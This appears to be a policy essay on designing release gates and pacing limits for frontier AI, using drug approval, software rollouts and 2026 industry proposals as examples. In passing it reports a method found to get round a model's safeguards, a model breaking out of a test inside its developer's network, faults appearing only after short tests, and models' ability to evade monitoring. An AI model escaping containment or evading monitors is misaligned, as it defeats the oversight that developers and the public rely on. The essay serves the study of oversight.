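A US government order has already led a developer to withdraw models that were in use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that an export control order on June 12 barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

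The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already known. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that competing models such as GPT-5.5 could do the same. The company added that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

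This account comes from Anthropic, the company that lost its product, and officials may have known more than they put in the letter. Still, the order halted use quickly but did poorly at most of what a safety checkpoint should do. It set no test for Anthropic to pass and gave no public evidence for the company to answer. Export law was also a poor fit because it regulates who may receive a technology, not how safe it is. Anthropic continued the product line and made a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, generally available in November.

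## How to keep gates meaningful at high speed

The export control order of June 2026 stopped Claude Fable 5 quickly but gave Anthropic no test to pass. A gate works better under time pressure if people have agreed beforehand what starts a review, what evidence ends it and who can refuse. Seven design rules help with this, though each has drawbacks and a determined team can get around any of them.

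### Triggers based on ability and exposure

The failures at Knight Capital, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare came from changes that nobody had classed as releases. The remedy is to start a review when a product measurably changes, whatever anyone calls the update. The product goes back to the reviewers when it can do noticeably more than the last version that passed a full review, or when its use or access has grown by a set amount.

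According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some AI developers' safety frameworks already do this for ability. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Computing power is easy to count, but a threshold based on it goes out of date as developers get more from each operation. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than the 10^26 operations above which California's SB 53 applies, and many used far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, so on those figures a trigger like California's could miss some of the most capable models in use.

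Exposure is easier to count and doesn't go out of date in the same way. A developer that held a review at every tenfold rise in use would hold six reviews as a product grew from 1,000 to a billion requests a day.

A team can still split a large change into small ones or describe its work as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face the same problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they try to decide which computing work makes AI more capable. They want a definition that holds up even if companies relabel their work, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that matters. That preference suits a safety trigger too, as long as the review it starts is short. If every false alarm delays work by a month, staff will look for ways to avoid the trigger.

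### A default of hold

Release dates often come before all the evidence is in. If the default is to hold, the release is delayed until the evidence is complete, but if the default is to go, someone has to argue for a delay without the proof that the missing test would have provided.

According to the maker of the lymphoma drug odronextamab, the FDA held the drug by default in 2024. OpenAI's rule for serious alerts also makes holding the default on paper, but in the September 2026 failure the run continued by default. OpenAI's *our principles* describes future periods when the company will have to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". A statement like this doesn't stop any work until someone decides that such a period has begun.

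The main drawback is delay, which grows with the number of tests a release has to wait for. If a release needs ten tests and each has a 10% chance of being late, at least one will be late for 65% of releases. With three tests, the figure is 27%. A long list of mandatory tests therefore causes frequent holds, and managers respond by granting frequent exceptions. If they grant exceptions to nine out of ten releases with late tests, the default in practice is to release. It is better to require a few tests that matter and publish the number of exceptions.

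Delaying some products also causes harm. A security update held for a week leaves customers open to attack, so a hold of an hour might be reasonable.

### Reserved time for slow faults

To set a minimum time, a team has to list the faults that develop slowly and estimate how long each takes to appear. The longest estimate becomes the minimum, and the team can speed up everything else. The FDA's two months of follow-up for COVID-19 vaccines was such a minimum. Claude Mythos Preview is evidence that a short test can miss slow faults, since its worst behaviour appeared only after Anthropic's 24-hour test.

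Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period for AI research. According to 凤凰网科技, after training a new model, developers would wait for some time before using frontier-advancing internal models to build stronger AI. This would give people a chance to find a model's faults before it is used to build its successor.

A product should be in limited use during a reserved period. The rule should also require a minimum amount of use, because otherwise three people trying a model for 14 days would satisfy it. Teams can also start the period with an early snapshot and replace it on day 13. The period should restart if the change could affect the slow fault, and someone outside the launch team should decide whether it could.

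### Staged exposure with automatic stops

Software firms' experience with canary releases is good evidence that staging catches common faults before they reach most users. A stage becomes a gate when someone writes a stop rule before it begins and software applies that rule. Otherwise, a team that has already scheduled the next stage finds reasons to excuse bad results.

Automatic stops also go off by mistake. If each hourly check has a 1% chance of stopping a sound version, the chance of at least one false stop in a day is 21%. To keep that daily chance near 1%, each check needs a false-stop rate of about 0.04%, and a limit that loose takes longer to catch a real fault. A developer can use tighter limits if restarting is quick.

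The usual ways to cheat are to fill the first stage with friendly users, to measure something that hardly moves, and to raise the limit after it has stopped a rollout. Selecting users at random prevents the first. Someone outside the team needs to own the limits to prevent the other two.

### Approval that expires

American accelerated approvals have no expiry date, so the FDA has to act to end one, even under the simpler procedure introduced in 2022. Withdrawing Makena's approval took four years after the drug's larger trial failed. If approvals expired unless the company delivered the promised evidence, the company would have to act to keep them. The European Union's conditional approvals for medicines work roughly this way, lasting one year at a time.

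Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits of AI developers. A conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. An expiry date alone would be too crude, since a model can change greatly before the date or hardly at all. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as safety culture, with reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

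Expiry can hurt people who already depend on the product. A gentler version of the rule would close the product to new users first and withdraw it from existing users later. Developers could game the rule by requesting one extension after another. If the number of users doubles every month, a three-month extension multiplies it by eight, which makes the next request harder to refuse. A cap on growth during the provisional period would remove most of this advantage.

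### A reviewer outside the launch team

A useful reviewer can block a launch and doesn't depend on the launch team for pay, promotion or the next contract. The in-house testers who had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update couldn't block it. METR's reviews of Anthropic show what independence can add, because METR agreed with the company's conclusion about risk but not with much of its reasoning.

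Independence from the team does not by itself make a reviewer effective. In DORA's surveys, software firms with outside approval boards had no fewer failures than firms without them, probably in part because a manager from another department knows little about the change. Reviewers therefore need time and access to learn the product, which is the main drawback of requiring outside review. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams.

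A company can also shop for a lenient reviewer. Suppose each of five auditors independently has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe product. If the company can ask all five and publish only the most favorable result, there is a 67% chance that at least one will pass it. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent this. They also want auditors to set their own criteria instead of only confirming the tests a company has picked.

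### Error budgets

Reliability engineers use an error budget to decide when a team is releasing too fast. They set a reliability target, and the budget is the shortfall it permits. Over 30 days, a target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of complete failure. Once the team has used that up, it stops releasing new features and works on reliability until old failures drop out of the 30-day window, though it normally still releases security fixes.

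Partial failures count in proportion to the share of requests affected, so a release that makes 2% of requests fail uses the budget at 20 times the sustainable rate and exhausts it in 36 hours. With a budget, nobody has to win an argument about caution on release day, and the launch team has a reason to test carefully because its own failures delay its next release. The team can cheat by measuring where failures don't show, or by agreeing on a target so loose that failures never exceed it.

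An error budget works when failures are frequent enough to reveal a problem before anything terrible happens, and when users recover from each one. Neither is true of a rare catastrophe, and stopping releases after one would not undo it. If a system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, there is a 55% chance that five years will pass without one. The budget would look untouched the whole time, and the team might take that as permission to go faster.

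For rare harms, a team can instead set a limit on warning signs, such as a model's attempts to get around a restriction. This is reasonable if people understand how the warning signs lead to the harm, but it gives no protection against a disaster that happens without them.

### How to measure a gate

Teams can test a gate by planting known faults in the work and counting how often reviewers find them. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate that passengers and managers could not have guessed from watching the queues.

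Planted faults also help estimate how many real faults reviewers miss. If reviewers find 18 of 20 planted faults, they catch about 90%, although with so few the true figure could be from 68% to 99%. If they also find 45 real faults, there were probably about 50, so they missed about five. Real faults are often harder to find than planted ones, which makes the estimate too optimistic. Reviewers mustn't know which faults are planted, and someone has to make sure all the planted faults are removed afterward.

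The escape rate is the share of all known faults that people discover only after the gate. It needs a fixed waiting period, say 90 days after each release, because newer releases look better than older ones when their faults have had less time to surface. The rate also falls if people stop looking for faults, so it means little unless they keep putting in about the same effort.

How often a gate stops a submission is easy to count but hard to interpret. A gate that never stops one may have led teams to prepare well, or its reviewers may be missing faults. If one submission in ten has a serious fault and reviewers catch half of these, they should stop 5% of submissions, and the chance of 50 approvals in a row is about 8%. After such a run, planting faults in submissions can show which explanation is right. A quota of refusals would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it with trivial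 objections.

The last measurement is the time from the first warning to a complete halt. People have to measure all of it in drills, including the time staff spend wondering whether they are allowed to stop the work. The mean matters more here than the median because expected harm depends on the mean. If nine drills take five minutes and one takes ten hours, the median is five minutes but the mean is over an hour. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how well it can oversee and interrupt the actions of its own AI agents.

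### A worked release

An imaginary developer wants to move a new snapshot of a coding model from internal use to a limited release and then to everyone. The snapshot may have either of two faults that earlier tests missed. It may delete a user's files, which the developer can usually restore, or send private data to an outsider, which nobody can undo. Every entry in this table is an assumption.

| Assumption | Value |
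|---|---|
| Internal use | 2,000 sessions a day for 10 days |
| Limited release | 50,000 randomly chosen accounts, 100,000 sessions a day for 14 days |
| General release | 10 million sessions a day |
| Sessions with deleted files | 1 in 10,000 with the old version, 1 in 2,000 with the faulty one |
| Sessions with leaked data | None with the old version, 1 in a million with the faulty one |
| Monitoring | Records every deletion and half of the leaks |
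| Time to halt | One hour after deletions reach the limit, one day after a recorded leak |
| Statistics | Cases are independent, rates are the same at each stage, and harm ends with the halt |

The deletion limits in the next table are assumptions too. A single recorded leak also stops the release at any stage. The other figures are calculated for one fault at a time.

| | Internal use | Limited release | General release |
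|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the stage | 20,000 | 1.4 million | No fixed end |
| Limit on deletions | 7 in the stage | 25 in a day | 100 in an hour |
| Chance that deletions stop a faulty snapshot | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Chance that deletions stop a snapshot no worse than the old version | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Close to zero |
| Expected deletions before the stage ends | 7 | 27 | 308 |
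| Chance that a recorded leak stops the stage | 1% | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| Expected leaks before the stage ends | 0.02 | 1.1 | 12 |

A developer that went straight to general release would expect 308 deletions before the halt. With all three stages, it would expect about 10, because internal use usually reveals the fault and the limited release catches it in nearly all other cases. A fifth of those deletions would have happened with the old version anyway.

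The stages reduce leaks much less, from an expected 12 to about 7, because half the time the limited release ends without a recorded leak and the snapshot goes to everyone. Extending the limited release from 14 days to 60 would reduce the expected number to about 2.6. Keeping it at 14 days but confirming a leak and halting within an hour instead of a day would reduce it slightly more, to about 2.2.

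Neither change brings the number of leaks close to zero, because monitoring finds a leak only after it has happened. A filter that blocked 90% of leaks would lower the original 7 to about 0.7 if monitoring also counted the blocked attempts and stopped the release because of them. If monitoring counted only successful leaks, the developer would notice the fault later, and the total would be about 3.

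The 14 days also help catch faults that take time to appear. Suppose 1 account in 1,000 develops a memory fault, but only after 12 days of use. The limited release would show about 50 cases in its last two days. A team could reach the same 1.4 million sessions in 10 days by adding accounts, but it would see none of these cases.

The assumption of equal rates is probably the weakest. Staff use a model differently from customers, and some customers will try to make it fail. A real developer should therefore recalculate after each stage using the rates it has observed, and hold back the snapshot until somebody outside the launch team has checked the result.

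### Competition and shared limits

All these rules take time, and a company that follows them can lose customers to one that doesn't. If two rivals each cut a four-week review to two weeks, neither gains on the other, and both products get half the review time. Either company would be unwise to restore the missing weeks alone, but a shared rule could let both restore them.

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman base both these limits and the case for building smarter AI on the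 belief that AI should give people as much power over their own lives as possible.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal to make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It presents the argument that cautious companies fall behind without common rules, and cites the competitive disadvantage caused by OpenAI's pause in September.

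They suggest using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the next piece of text a one-in-eight probability has a perplexity of 8, and better predictors score lower. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, which developers track during pretraining, the first stage of training. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported a week earlier that Jakub Pachocki was proposing it as a common metric.

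Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, although they help competitors see where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate to be one of several tracking measures. A METR employee he quotes was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to computing power alone, because much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

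Downes's short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair as the proposal stands, because Altman and Brockman give no first limit, inspector or penalty. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that a score can show when a model needs extra scrutiny, but reviewers still need a separate test of whether people can monitor it well enough. OpenAI has suggested a way to decide when a model needs extra scrutiny but has not yet described the monitoring test.

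Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea, offers to work on shared measures and publishes Anthropic's loss curve. His main goal is to prevent AI from improving its successors without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

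First, a limit on loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and now accounts for much of what models can do. In his figures, reported by 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it was less able.

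Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong, with almost no downside. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a higher risk of unwanted behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period.

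An independent estimate supports the first objection. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a broad index of ability rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If this holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does. Under a cap, companies would also put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

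Perplexity therefore works better as one of several triggers than as the limit itself. The two companies disagree about less than the exchange might suggest, since Pachocki and Altman also wanted other measurements beside it. Kaplan's extra measures make the rule harder to evade but also harder to apply, because people can argue for months about whether a model has become better at evading a monitor.

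Somebody has to check whatever measure is used. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and limit the share that goes into making models more capable. They admit that a company determined to cheat could get around simple logs. With more thorough auditing, they think the error could stay around 6%, which would be low enough to detect a large breach of an agreement but not a small one.

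### Institutions as a brake

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They also expect people and organizations to change more slowly than the technology, and this slower change to set the pace of AI's effects. They disagree both with those who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and with those who treat existing institutions as fixed. They want model alignment alongside other defences, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected of these.

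Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask whether testing can become faster and more efficient, for instance through computer simulation. This is the right approach to most gates. A trial includes weeks of paperwork as well as months in which a side effect might appear, and shortening it safely requires separating the two.

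Their argument is weaker if anyone takes it to mean that slow institutions are themselves a protection. A slow organization delays the benefits and harms only of products it has to adopt. It offers no protection against a model that breaks out of a test inside the developer's own network, as happened in July 2026, before any hospital or government office had decided whether to use it. Bottlenecks are also the first thing managers try to remove, and there may be no safety purpose anyone can cite for keeping them.

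Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. If the gap persists, developers can automate checks that have a definite answer but should still have people make open-ended judgements.

### The risk of paperwork

Experienced managers will object that all this just produces paperwork. They will say that teams learn what a reviewer wants to read, the safety case grows to 200 pages, and everyone signs it. Past reviews support their objection. NASA proposals once collected 25 or 30 sign-offs, and approval boards at some British financial firms had never refused a change. Brundage and colleagues themselves fear that AI audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

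The objection is a good reason to have few gates and to test them, but not to abandon them. Paperwork survives because nobody can tell it apart from a working check, and planted faults show the difference. If a two-week review finds one of 20 planted faults, the company should redesign the review, or drop it and reassign the reviewers. If it finds 18, complaints about the forms carry less weight, although some of the forms may still be unnecessary.

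Any measurement that affects people's careers will in time become a target. The people who run a gate therefore shouldn't plant the faults or choose which results to publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest a separate body to oversee auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. This extra layer could also become a ritual, but it would need far fewer people than the audits. It could test auditors the same way, by giving them a case with a known fault and seeing whether they find it.
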